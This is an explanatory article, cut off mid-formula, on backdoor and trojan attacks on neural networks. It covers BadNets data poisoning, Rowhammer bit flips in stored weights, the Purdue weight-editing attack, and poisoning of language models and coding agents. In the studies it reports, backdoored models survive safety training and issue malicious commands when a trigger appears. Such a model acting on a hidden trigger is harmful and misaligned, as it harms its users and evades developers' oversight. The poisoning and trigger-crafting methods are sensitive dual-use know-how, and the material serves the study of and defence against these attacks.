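# Trojan and Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks: Poisoned Training, Bit Flips and Edited Weights

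## What a backdoor is and how a network's weights are stored

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on a set of examples. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On every other input, the network works as its owner expects. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what has become the standard example, a road-sign classifier that reads signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a yellow sticky note on it.

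*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea back to 2013 but dates the surge of attacks to 2017. The risk comes largely from running weights that somebody else produced. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud service to do it or download a finished network and adapt it. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded several years of work on detecting backdoors under the name TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core difficulty is that trojans lie dormant during normal testing.

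Researchers have planted backdoors through the training data, the weight file, the chip that runs the network and the memory that holds the weights during use. Understanding these attacks requires knowing how a network turns an image into a label and how a row of bits represents a single weight.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one score for each class it can name. It computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants (the biases), and puts every sum through a simple non-linear function φ. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer *i* computes

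a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} is the output of the layer before. The outputs are the activations, and the unit that produces one of them is a neuron. The final classification layer combines the last activations into one score per class. A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the answer.

Take a classifier that tells stop signs from speed limits using three numbers between 0 and 1: the redness *r* of the sign, its whiteness *w*, and the brightness *c* of one corner pixel, which is dark in ordinary photographs. Its hidden layer has three neurons, and φ replaces negative sums with zero:

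h1 = max(0, r − w)  
h2 = max(0, w − r)  
h3 = max(0, c − 0.5)

The final layer computes the two scores:

stop = 2·h1 + 0·h2 + 0·h3  
speed limit = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 0·h3

A stop sign with r = 0.9, w = 0.2 and c = 0 gives h1 = 0.7 and zero for the other two neurons. The scores are 1.4 and 0, which softmax turns into a probability of about 80% for "stop". The third neuron reacts to a bright corner, but its weights in the final layer are zero, so it doesn't affect the scores.

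Now suppose one weight, the last one in the speed-limit line, is changed from 0 to 3.2. Photographs with a dark corner keep exactly the same scores, because h3 is still 0. A bright sticker on the corner makes c = 1 and h3 = 0.5, which raises the speed-limit score to 1.6, above 1.4. The network now outputs "speed limit", with a probability of about 55%.

Real networks have millions of weights, and nobody can tell what a given weight does by looking at it, but the same principle applies. Gu and colleagues reason that an attacker would ideally add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the main one. The user usually fixes the network's structure, however, so the attacker has to find weights that do both jobs within it. Here, the idle third neuron serves as the second network.

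### The definition and its two measures

Write F for the honest network and G for the altered one, which has the same structure. Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, and t the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. An ideal backdoor satisfies two conditions:

for clean inputs x: label of G(x) = label of F(x)  
for triggered inputs: label of G(T(x)) = t

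For images, T is often a patch. *HAMLOCK* (2025) writes the patched image as x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ, where δ is the pattern and the mask m equals 1 on the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. In the toy classifier, the mask selects the corner pixel and δ is white.

Real attacks meet both conditions only approximately, so Gu and colleagues loosen them. They replace the first with a requirement that G reach at least the accuracy the user demands on a set of test examples. Their second condition lets the attacker's label depend on the input, so it also covers an attacker who wants two classes swapped. They also count untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do. A trigger may send inputs of every class to the target, or it may work on only one class, such as stop signs but not yield signs. Reese and colleagues call these global and class-conditional triggers. Their test team trained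 some networks with the trigger on other classes as well, so that it had no effect there.

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Gao and colleagues define clean accuracy as the proportion of trigger-free test inputs that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate is the proportion of test inputs that the network assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) had already expressed the success rate as a probability and gave more than 90% as an example of a high one. The toy classifier assigns a photograph with the sticker to the target class whenever r − w is below 0.8. If 93 of 100 stop-sign photographs meet that condition, the attack success rate is 93%, and clean accuracy is unchanged.

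Test inputs that already belong to the target class inflate the success rate, because classifying them correctly counts as a success. On a balanced ten-class test that includes them, an accurate network with no backdoor would score about 10%. An attack can be dangerous even with a low success rate, since someone who can repeatedly show a face-recognition gate the same pair of glasses may be content with one success in ten. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) observes that the success rate has become the field's dominant measure and that attacks typically aim to maximise it.

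Users normally check a network on a validation set, which consists of labeled examples kept out of training. This check cannot reveal a backdoor because none of the examples contains the trigger. It measures only the first condition, which the attacker has made sure the network satisfies. Testing the toy classifier on a million more photographs with dark corners would not reveal the backdoor either.

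There are too many possible triggers for a user to try them all. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels, each either black or white, allows 512 patterns and fits into a 28 × 28 image in 676 positions. That makes 346,112 candidates, each of which the user would have to test on many images. If each pixel can be any of 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10²⁴ candidates. The trigger might also be larger than nine pixels, or be a colour tint over the whole picture.

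Poor accuracy is not a reliable sign of a trojan either. Reese and colleagues note that a network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and they call such false alarms a major problem throughout the programme.

### Adversarial examples need no tampering

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has modified slightly so that an unaltered network gets them wrong. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious software. The toy classifier has such bugs before anyone changes its weights. It barely classifies a faded stop sign with r = 0.52 and w = 0.50 as "stop", and raising w to 0.54 makes it classify the sign as a speed limit. The same change doesn't affect the result for the bright red sign from before. An attacker therefore has to work out a new change for each input, and the network's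 weights determine which change will work. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and changes the weights to fit it, so one sticker can work on every sign.

The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. Researchers have computed universal adversarial patches, single patterns that fool an honest network on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor, but note that its form depends on the network's weaknesses and that it usually succeeds less often than a real trigger, especially when the attacker wants one specific label. Reese and colleagues add "natural trojans", shortcuts that a network learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Their test team tried to make its networks robust against adversarial examples, so that a strong reaction to a patch would be better evidence of a planted trojan, but the confusion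 with planted trojans persisted. A user who has received only G cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it has a backdoor, because the definition compares G with an honest F.

Ordinary data poisoning is easier to separate. Its aim is to make the network worse overall, which a validation set shows at once.

### What a threat model has to state

A success rate of 99% means little without a description of what the attacker had to be able to do, which security researchers call a threat model. For a backdoor, the threat model must specify at which stage the attacker acts, what they know and can change, and whether they can get the trigger into the network's inputs.

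| Stage | What the attacker alters | Someone in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, often with their labels | A contributor to a public dataset |
| Training | The training procedure or the weights it returns | A cloud service that trains networks for customers |
| Distribution | The weights of a finished network | Someone who republishes a popular model |
| Chip | The circuits that run the network | A party to the chip's design or manufacture |
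| Running memory | Stored bits of the weights during use | Another customer's program on the same server |

Gao and colleagues list two further routes: tampering with the software libraries that networks run on, and joint training by many participants, some of them malicious. The stage of an attack matters to the defender because a check cannot detect changes made after it. Inspecting the training data does not reveal later edits to the finished weights, and even a check of the weight file misses changes made in memory after the file has loaded.

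*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system including its structure and training data, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box attackers fall between them. The cases in the security literature use "white-box" a little more loosely, to mean full knowledge of the structure and weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard white-box access as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing against the worst case. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, an attack on weights in memory, call it realistic because so many networks come from public repositories. Both views can be right, because the assumption is easy to justify if a company runs a downloaded model unchanged and much harder if it trained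 its own and kept the weights private.

Knowing a network's details helps an attacker only if they can act on that knowledge. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), a study of faults in stored weights, compares an attacker who can choose which bit to flip with a "blind" one who cannot. It finds that full knowledge of the network gives the blind attacker no significant advantage. Attackers' capabilities differ as widely at other stages. One attacker can rewrite every weight, while another can add training images but cannot choose their labels.

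Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time. Attackers who alter weights directly don't need to control the training data, but they usually still need to put the trigger in the input. A pattern of faint pixel changes may work on image files but fail against a camera on a road, where distance, angle and light interfere. Many studies therefore use stickers and glasses as triggers. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes at least one exception, a backdoor that a hardware fault activates during computation, so the trigger never appears in the input.

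### How memory stores a weight

The toy backdoor required changing one weight from 0 to 3.2. The number format determines how hard that change is for an attacker who can flip single bits.

A quantised network stores each weight as a small integer, usually of 8 bits, together with a scaling factor Δ for the layer. Roy and colleagues give the rule for recovering the weight:

W = (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀) · Δ

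The b's are the eight bits, with b₇ on the left. This scheme, called two's complement, gives the top bit a value of −128 so that the eight bits can also represent negative numbers. The integer 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, while flipping the lowest bit gives 4. With Δ = 0.05, the original weight is 0.25. Flipping the top bit changes it to −6.15, and flipping the lowest bit changes it to 0.20.

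In the toy classifier with the same Δ, the idle weight is stored as 00000000. Flipping b₆ gives 01000000, or 64, so the weight becomes 64 × 0.05 = 3.2. This single flip turns the clean network into the backdoored one. However many of its bits are flipped, an 8-bit weight with this scaling factor stays between −6.40 and 6.35.

The more usual format, 32-bit floating point, has no such narrow limits. It works like scientific notation in base 2, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, the digits of the number. Hong and colleagues use the example 0.15625, which equals 1.25 × 2⁻³. So that it can express negative exponents, the format stores the exponent plus 127. Here that is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11111100, or 252, and the number becomes

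1.25 × 2^(252 − 127) = 1.25 × 2¹²⁵ ≈ 5.3 × 10³⁷

When a neuron multiplies a normal activation by this weight, the product is so large that every other term in the neuron's sum becomes negligible. Flipping one of the other bits has far less effect. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.15625 into −0.15625, and flipping the sixteenth mantissa bit from the left changes the value by about two millionths.

Flipping the highest exponent bit is an obvious way to ruin a network, but a backdoor needs a smaller change to the weight. Suppose a few ordinary photographs have a corner brightness of 0.51, so that h3 = 0.01. With a weight of 3.2, the neuron adds 0.032 to the speed-limit score, which hardly ever matters. If the weight is 5.3 × 10³⁷ instead, the network classifies all of those photographs as speed limits, which lowers clean accuracy and can reveal the backdoor.

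### Why reading one row of memory can change another

Attackers can flip bits in several ways, including with lasers and by disturbing the supply voltage. One method, Rowhammer, needs no physical access because an ordinary program can carry it out. It exploits a weakness in DRAM, the main memory of most computers.

A DRAM cell holds one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, behind a transistor that acts as a gate. The cells sit in rows, and one wire, the wordline, opens all the gates in a row. To read a row, the memory raises the voltage on its wordline, senses the charges and writes them back, then lowers the voltage to close the row. Capacitors leak, so the memory must refresh every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. A refresh writes back whatever value it reads, so if a cell has lost so much charge that it reads as the opposite value, the refresh makes the error permanent.

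Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeatedly opening and closing one row makes some cells in nearby rows leak fast enough to fail before their next refresh. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, after as few as 139,000 accesses. Opening and closing a row takes around 50 nanoseconds, so about 1.3 million cycles fit between two refreshes, about nine times that minimum. In a control experiment, the program read from a row that stayed open and no bits flipped, so the cause had to be the switching of the wordline rather than the reading.

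The authors could only guess at the physics inside the chip, and later work has filled in much of it. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes two mechanisms, which depend on where the disturbing wordline runs relative to the cell. In one, defects near the wordline capture electrons while the row is open and release them when it closes; some drift into the neighbouring cell and pull its voltage down, which turns a 1 into a 0. In the other, the open wordline draws electrons out of the neighbouring cell and not all of them return, which turns a 0 into a 1. (Some chips store a 1 as the low voltage, and there the directions reverse.)

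Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, tested 96 chips from the three big manufacturers and found flips in both directions in all of them. Device models had predicted that disturbance from both sides of a row would produce only flips from 1 to 0, but the 0-to-1 flips appeared first. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* reproduces this in simulation once the model includes the unequal distances of the two wordlines from the cell and the uneven distribution of the defects. The direction of a flip matters for an attack on weights. The toy backdoor, for example, needs b₆ to go from 0 to 1, so it can't use a cell that flips only from 1 to 0.

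Denser memory has made the effect easier to cause, since smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) gives the number of row openings needed as 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power variant. The newer figures count openings of each of two neighbouring rows, so the comparison is not exact, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop.

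Neural networks are a convenient target for such errors because a service that answers queries loads a network's weights into memory once and then only reads them. A flipped bit therefore stays in place and affects every later prediction until the service reloads the weights.

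## BadNets: a backdoor taught through poisoned training data

An attacker who does not know which of a network's weights to change can plant a backdoor through training instead. Early attackers added examples of the hidden behaviour to the training data and let the usual training procedure find weights that fit them.

A 2013 proof of concept hid ordinary malware in a neural network. Training stored a program in the weights alongside the network's legitimate task, and a particular input retrieved it. *Neural Trojans* (2017), which appeared within months of BadNets, considers a system designer who relies on a network trained elsewhere. According to *A Survey on Neural Trojans*, mixing a few examples of a trigger pattern into the training data was enough to embed a hidden function.

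### Two ways to get a network from somebody else

Gu and colleagues consider two kinds of user. The first sends the network's structure and the training data to a cloud service and gets weights back. This user then checks the weights on a private validation set that the service never sees. The service controls everything else, so it can add training examples, change the training settings or even write weights by hand.

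The other user downloads a trained network from a public repository and retrains part of it for a new task, which is called transfer learning. This makes the attack harder because the user changes some of the weights afterward.

For both users, Gu and colleagues rely mainly on data poisoning. They pick a share p of the training images at random, copy them, add the trigger to each copy and give it the label they want. The copies join the originals, so the network trains on

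D′ = D ∪ {(T(x), t) : x in S}, with |S| = p·|D|

where D is the clean training set, S the chosen images, and T(x) and t have the same meaning as before. Training then runs as usual.

The toy road-sign classifier shows why this produces a backdoor. Its third neuron, h3, reacts to a bright corner, and the weight v that connects h3 to the speed-limit score starts at 0. With the standard loss for classifiers, each training example changes v by

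Δv = η · (y − q) · h3

Here η is the step size, and q is the probability that the network currently assigns to "speed limit". The label y is 1 if the example is labeled "speed limit" and 0 otherwise. A clean photograph has a dark corner, so h3 is 0 and v does not change.

The poisoned example is the bright red stop sign with a sticker on its corner, labeled "speed limit". The network initially gives that label a probability of 0.20, and h3 is 0.5. With η = 1, the first step raises v by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If no other weight changes, v passes 2.8 on the ninth step, and from then on the network classifies the stickered sign as a speed limit. Training on a million clean photographs between these steps would not have slowed this down. In real networks the effect is less tidy because ordinary images and triggers share most of their neurons, but training still pushes the weights toward some combination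 that responds to the trigger.

### One bright pixel on a handwritten digit

The first BadNets experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network trained on clean data classified 99.5% of them correctly. Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner as the trigger, after checking that this corner is always dark in the original images.

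BadNets trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned data, and sometimes slightly lower. For every pair of digits, at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the label the attacker wanted.

A harder version of the attack trained the network to output the next digit whenever the pixel was bright, so that a 3 was classified as a 4. The network still had to recognize the digit, so it could not rely on associating the pixel with one label. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, and the network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data.

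The first layer of such a network consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image and respond to particular shapes. In the backdoored networks, training had turned some filters into dedicated detectors for the trigger, much like the toy classifier's third neuron.

Gu and colleagues' attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, or thousands of images. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. In some cases, they also had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn both the normal task and the backdoor. A cloud service training the network could change those settings unnoticed, but someone who only contributes images to the dataset could not change them.

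### Stop signs with a sticker

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues trained a network to find and classify traffic signs in pictures from a car's camera, using 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They pasted it digitally onto the signs in the poisoned images, scaled to the size of each sign.

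| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues reported that the backdoors reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%. This holds for the yellow square, and the flower network gained slightly, but the bomb network lost 2.9 points. Every backdoored network also got worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, by between 3.6 and 12 points, which the average accuracy doesn't show. A user might have noticed this by comparing the accuracy for each class with that of a network trained on clean data, but someone who outsources training usually doesn't have one.

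Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a trigger learned from digitally altered images can work on a real object, but not how reliably it works at other distances or in poor light.

In another variant, the sticker was meant to produce any wrong label. The network trained on clean data still classified 82.0% of the stickered signs correctly, while the backdoored network classified only 1.3% correctly. This backdoor lowered accuracy on clean signs by 3.6 percentage points.

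### What survived retraining on Swedish signs

The traffic-sign networks had no obvious trigger filters in their first layer, probably because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues instead found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer, meaning the last layer built from sliding filters. Their position matters for transfer learning, which often keeps the convolutional layers, on the theory that they detect generally useful shapes, and retrains only the layers after them.

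To simulate such a user, the researchers took the backdoored American network, replaced its later layers and trained them from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes. The trigger neurons still responded to the sticker after this retraining. On clean Swedish signs, the new network was right 74.9% of the time, slightly better than the 72.7% of one derived from an American network without the backdoor. With the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network scored 70.2%.

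So the backdoor survived in a weaker form. The training data for the new layers contained no examples linking the sticker to a label, and the attack now only caused errors instead of producing the attacker's chosen answer.

To get the 25% drop reported in the BadNets abstract, the attacker also had to multiply the weights leading into the trigger neurons before publishing the American network, so that those neurons responded more strongly. With a factor of 20, accuracy on stickered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's score on the same kind of images, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. Larger factors lowered both figures further, with accuracy on clean signs falling to 59.4% at a factor of 100. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive somebody else's retraining therefore has to accept a less accurate network, and users may choose a different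 one.

### Attackers who can only add examples

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can only slip a small number of examples into the training set. About 50 examples were enough for a success rate above 90% in face recognition. An attack could therefore come from anyone who can contribute to a dataset, not just from a dishonest cloud service.

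These added examples carry wrong labels, so a person who looks through the data may spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Barni, Kallas and Tondi showed in 2019 that an attacker can avoid this with clean-label poisoning. They added a faint pattern to some images of the target class and left the correct labels unchanged. The network learns to treat the pattern as evidence for that class, so adding the pattern to an image of another class can make the network assign it to the target class.

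Poisoning with correctly labelled images takes more of them, because the network learns little from an example it already gets right. In the toy classifier, if the sticker is on a genuine speed-limit sign that the network already recognises with a probability of 0.80, the first step raises v by only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, a quarter of the increase from the mislabelled stop sign. The steps shrink as that probability rises, so v takes about 55 steps to reach 2.8 instead of nine.

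Other attackers do without the original training data altogether and start from a published network's weights.

### Safety training did not remove the backdoor

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and then post-train it on smaller, selected datasets to make it a useful and safe assistant. An attacker can poison the data for either stage. If the attacker poisons the pretraining data, post-training resembles the Swedish experiment because it changes the weights after the model has trained on that data.

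In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether such training removes a backdoor. They trained language models to misbehave on a trigger. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt mentioned one year and code with security holes when it mentioned another. The behaviour persisted through the safety training of the time. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the failure of these methods as a reason to develop new defences.

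The experiment was about removing backdoors. The researchers had full control over the training that planted them, so the results do not show how much poisoned data an outsider would need.

### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Researchers had usually expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply proportionally more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

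They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount in separate runs. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

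The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, but the larger share gave no advantage. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same point of training in all the models.

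One possible explanation for this result comes from the toy classifier, where clean photographs never changed the weight v, so only the number of stickered photographs mattered. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

They checked the finding on a second behaviour, a switch from English to German, by continuing to train an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and again the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same held when they fine-tuned a finished assistant to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more clean data made little difference, and the assistant still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

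The result has limits. Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model and about the least useful to an attacker. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and the pretraining experiments did not include the post-training that commercial models go through. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They tested only three mixtures and did not derive a general rule from them.

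### When the hidden behaviour is an action

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of those limits by studying agents, which are language models that act by running commands on a computer, and by carrying the training through to the end. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text, and wants the finished agent to run a malicious command when the trigger appears. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on the same 100 billion tokens.

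Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or 500,000 documents in the more effective design. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's request without the attacker doing anything. After clean post-training, the agent with 4 billion weights produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller models. All three had seen the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the difference came from their size. Post-training barely weakened the backdoor, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

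The form of the documents mattered. When they imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the largest agent's success rate was 3.2%. The successful documents stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a habit of replying more easily than a learned belief, though they did not test this explanation directly.

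The attack rarely worked with smaller numbers of poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, it worked on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 50,000 it worked on 0.8%, and with the full 500,000 it worked on 20.0% in a comparable run. These tests used a rare string of characters as the trigger, which was consistently much weaker than the file path, and each number of documents was tested only once. Still, the results suggest that 250 documents, which were enough for one very simple behaviour, are not enough for every behaviour.

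### Poisoned coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned published models can make coding agents run malicious code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the problem. The attacker in that study is a modern version of the BadNets repository attacker and fine-tunes an open model, plants a backdoor and publishes the result for others to download.

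A coding agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its task and tools and carries out its tool calls. In the attack by Syros and colleagues, the trigger sits in something the agent reads while it works, such as a file. The model then issues a harmful tool call, which the harness executes like any other. Syros and colleagues tested three harmful actions on two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights.

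This attack took far more poison, relative to the data, than the gibberish attack. The fine-tuning set held about 2,400 clean examples of solved programming tasks. When poisoned examples numbered 10% of that or less, the backdoor never fired in code repositories unlike those in training. At 25%, or about 600 examples, it succeeded there in 33% to 63% of trials, and at 50% it succeeded in 84% to 95%. On tasks that resembled the training data, 25% was enough for a success rate of at least 86%. The models needed less poison to learn the backdoor than to apply it in unfamiliar repositories, so testing a lightly poisoned model only on familiar data would overstate how reliably the attack works elsewhere.

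The attack's success also depended on the model acknowledging the trigger in its written reasoning. When Syros and colleagues left this acknowledgment out of the poisoned examples, the success rate in unfamiliar repositories dropped to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. A user who reads the reasoning could therefore catch this version of the attack, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless.

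The poisoned fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Syros and colleagues then gave the models a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an automatic check rewards correct solutions. This raised the smaller model's score to 40.9% and left its backdoor intact, with a success rate of 96.2%. On a second test, which covers work in a terminal, it scored 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%.

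They conclude that a backdoored model can outperform the clean one and so attract users. But the comparison favors the backdoored model, because the clean model did not get the same extra training. The larger model also recovered less than the summary suggests. Its SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% after poisoning and was 47.3% after reinforcement learning. Many of its failures were runs that exceeded the time limit. Excluding those runs, it scored within about a point of the original.

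The backdoor also worked in harnesses that weren't used for the poisoning, though less reliably. The smaller model's success rate was 97% in Claude Code (the harness used for the poisoned examples), 74% in one called Pi and 37% in OpenAI's Codex. Syros and colleagues could also make the backdoor fire only if the harness offered one particular tool. With that tool present, the larger model carried out the attack in 95% of trials. Without it, or in Pi, the same trigger had no effect. A buyer who tests a model in a different harness from the one used at work could therefore miss the backdoor even when using the right trigger.

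## The Purdue attack: altering a published network without its training data

Researchers and companies often publish a trained network but not its training data. Gu and colleagues mixed poisoned images into the original training set, which an attacker who has only the published weights cannot do. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), first released as a technical report in 2017, Liu, Ma and colleagues at Purdue University showed how to attack a network without its original training set.

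Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a network, changes some of its weights and publishes the altered copy. The attacker has white-box access to the network, but has no training or test data and took no part in the original training. The researchers imagine, for example, a self-driving network that makes a U-turn whenever a certain sign stands by the road.

The Purdue researchers worked mainly with VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people from photographs. The altered version was meant to identify anyone as one chosen person, such as the actor A.J. Buckley, when the photograph contained a small semi-transparent patch.

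Liu and colleagues tried an obvious approach, which was to take face photographs from some other public collection, add a patch, label them all as the target and continue training. The network then assigned 99% of the patched photographs from that collection to the target, but only 36% of patched photographs of people it had originally been trained to recognize. They explain that this kind of training changes the weights only slightly, to preserve what the network has learned, and that such small changes can't outweigh its strong response to a face from its original training.

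The Purdue researchers report two success rates, one for images from the network's own dataset ("original data"), which they used only for testing, and one for similar images from elsewhere ("external data"). Original data is usually the harder test for the attacker.

### Computing a patch that excites one neuron

In the method that worked, the attacker chooses only the shape and position of the trigger. To find its colours, the attacker picks a neuron in a hidden layer and searches for those that give the neuron a very high activation.

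Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on input x, and g the value the attacker aims for. The search tries to minimise

cost(x) = (g − a(x))²

with one such term for each neuron if there are several. It starts with random values inside the patch and zeros everywhere else, and then repeats the step

x ← x − η · m ∘ ∂cost/∂x

The derivative measures how the cost changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. As before, η is the step size and m is the mask that selects the patch. The sign ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so only the patch changes. Unlike ordinary training, this search adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed.

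In the toy road-sign classifier, the attacker could pick the neuron h3 = max(0, c − 0.5), use the corner pixel as the patch and aim for g = 0.5. If the corner starts at c = 0.6, then h3 = 0.1 and the derivative is −2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = −0.8. With η = 0.25, the first step raises c to 0.8, the next raises it to 0.9, and the corner gradually approaches white. If the corner started dark, the search would leave it unchanged, because h3 is 0 for every c below 0.5 and small changes to c would not affect it.

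Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a patch in the shape of the Apple logo. With the plain logo, the selected neuron has an activation of 0.1. They set g to 100, so the cost starts at about 9,980. The search ends with a multicoloured logo that raises the activation to 10 and lowers the cost to 8,100. The activation is still far below 100, but the hundredfold increase was large enough for the attack.

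Some neurons hardly respond to any patch. Liu and colleagues found that these tend to have weak connections to the neighbouring layers, so they chose the neuron with the largest sum of absolute incoming weights. In one comparison on the face network, the chosen neuron's activation rose from 0 to 107, while that of a randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0. The finished attack succeeded on 91.6% of original images with the well-connected neuron and on 47.4% with the random one. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 71.7% against 57.3%.

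### Substitutes for the missing photographs

The attacker still needs examples of what the network should keep doing. Liu and colleagues made them with the same kind of search, but this time they let the whole image change and aimed for a probability of 1 for a particular person. For faces, they started from the average of many public photographs. In their example, the network gave this average image a probability of only 0.1 of being the chosen person. They repeated the search for each of the 2,622 people.

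Most of the resulting images look nothing like the person. They only have to produce the right answer in the network, so that retraining on them preserves its existing behaviour. The raw images also contain sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the network might learn as if they were facial features. After each step, the attacker therefore replaces the image x with a smoother image y that minimises

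½ · Σ(x − y)² + λ · V(y)

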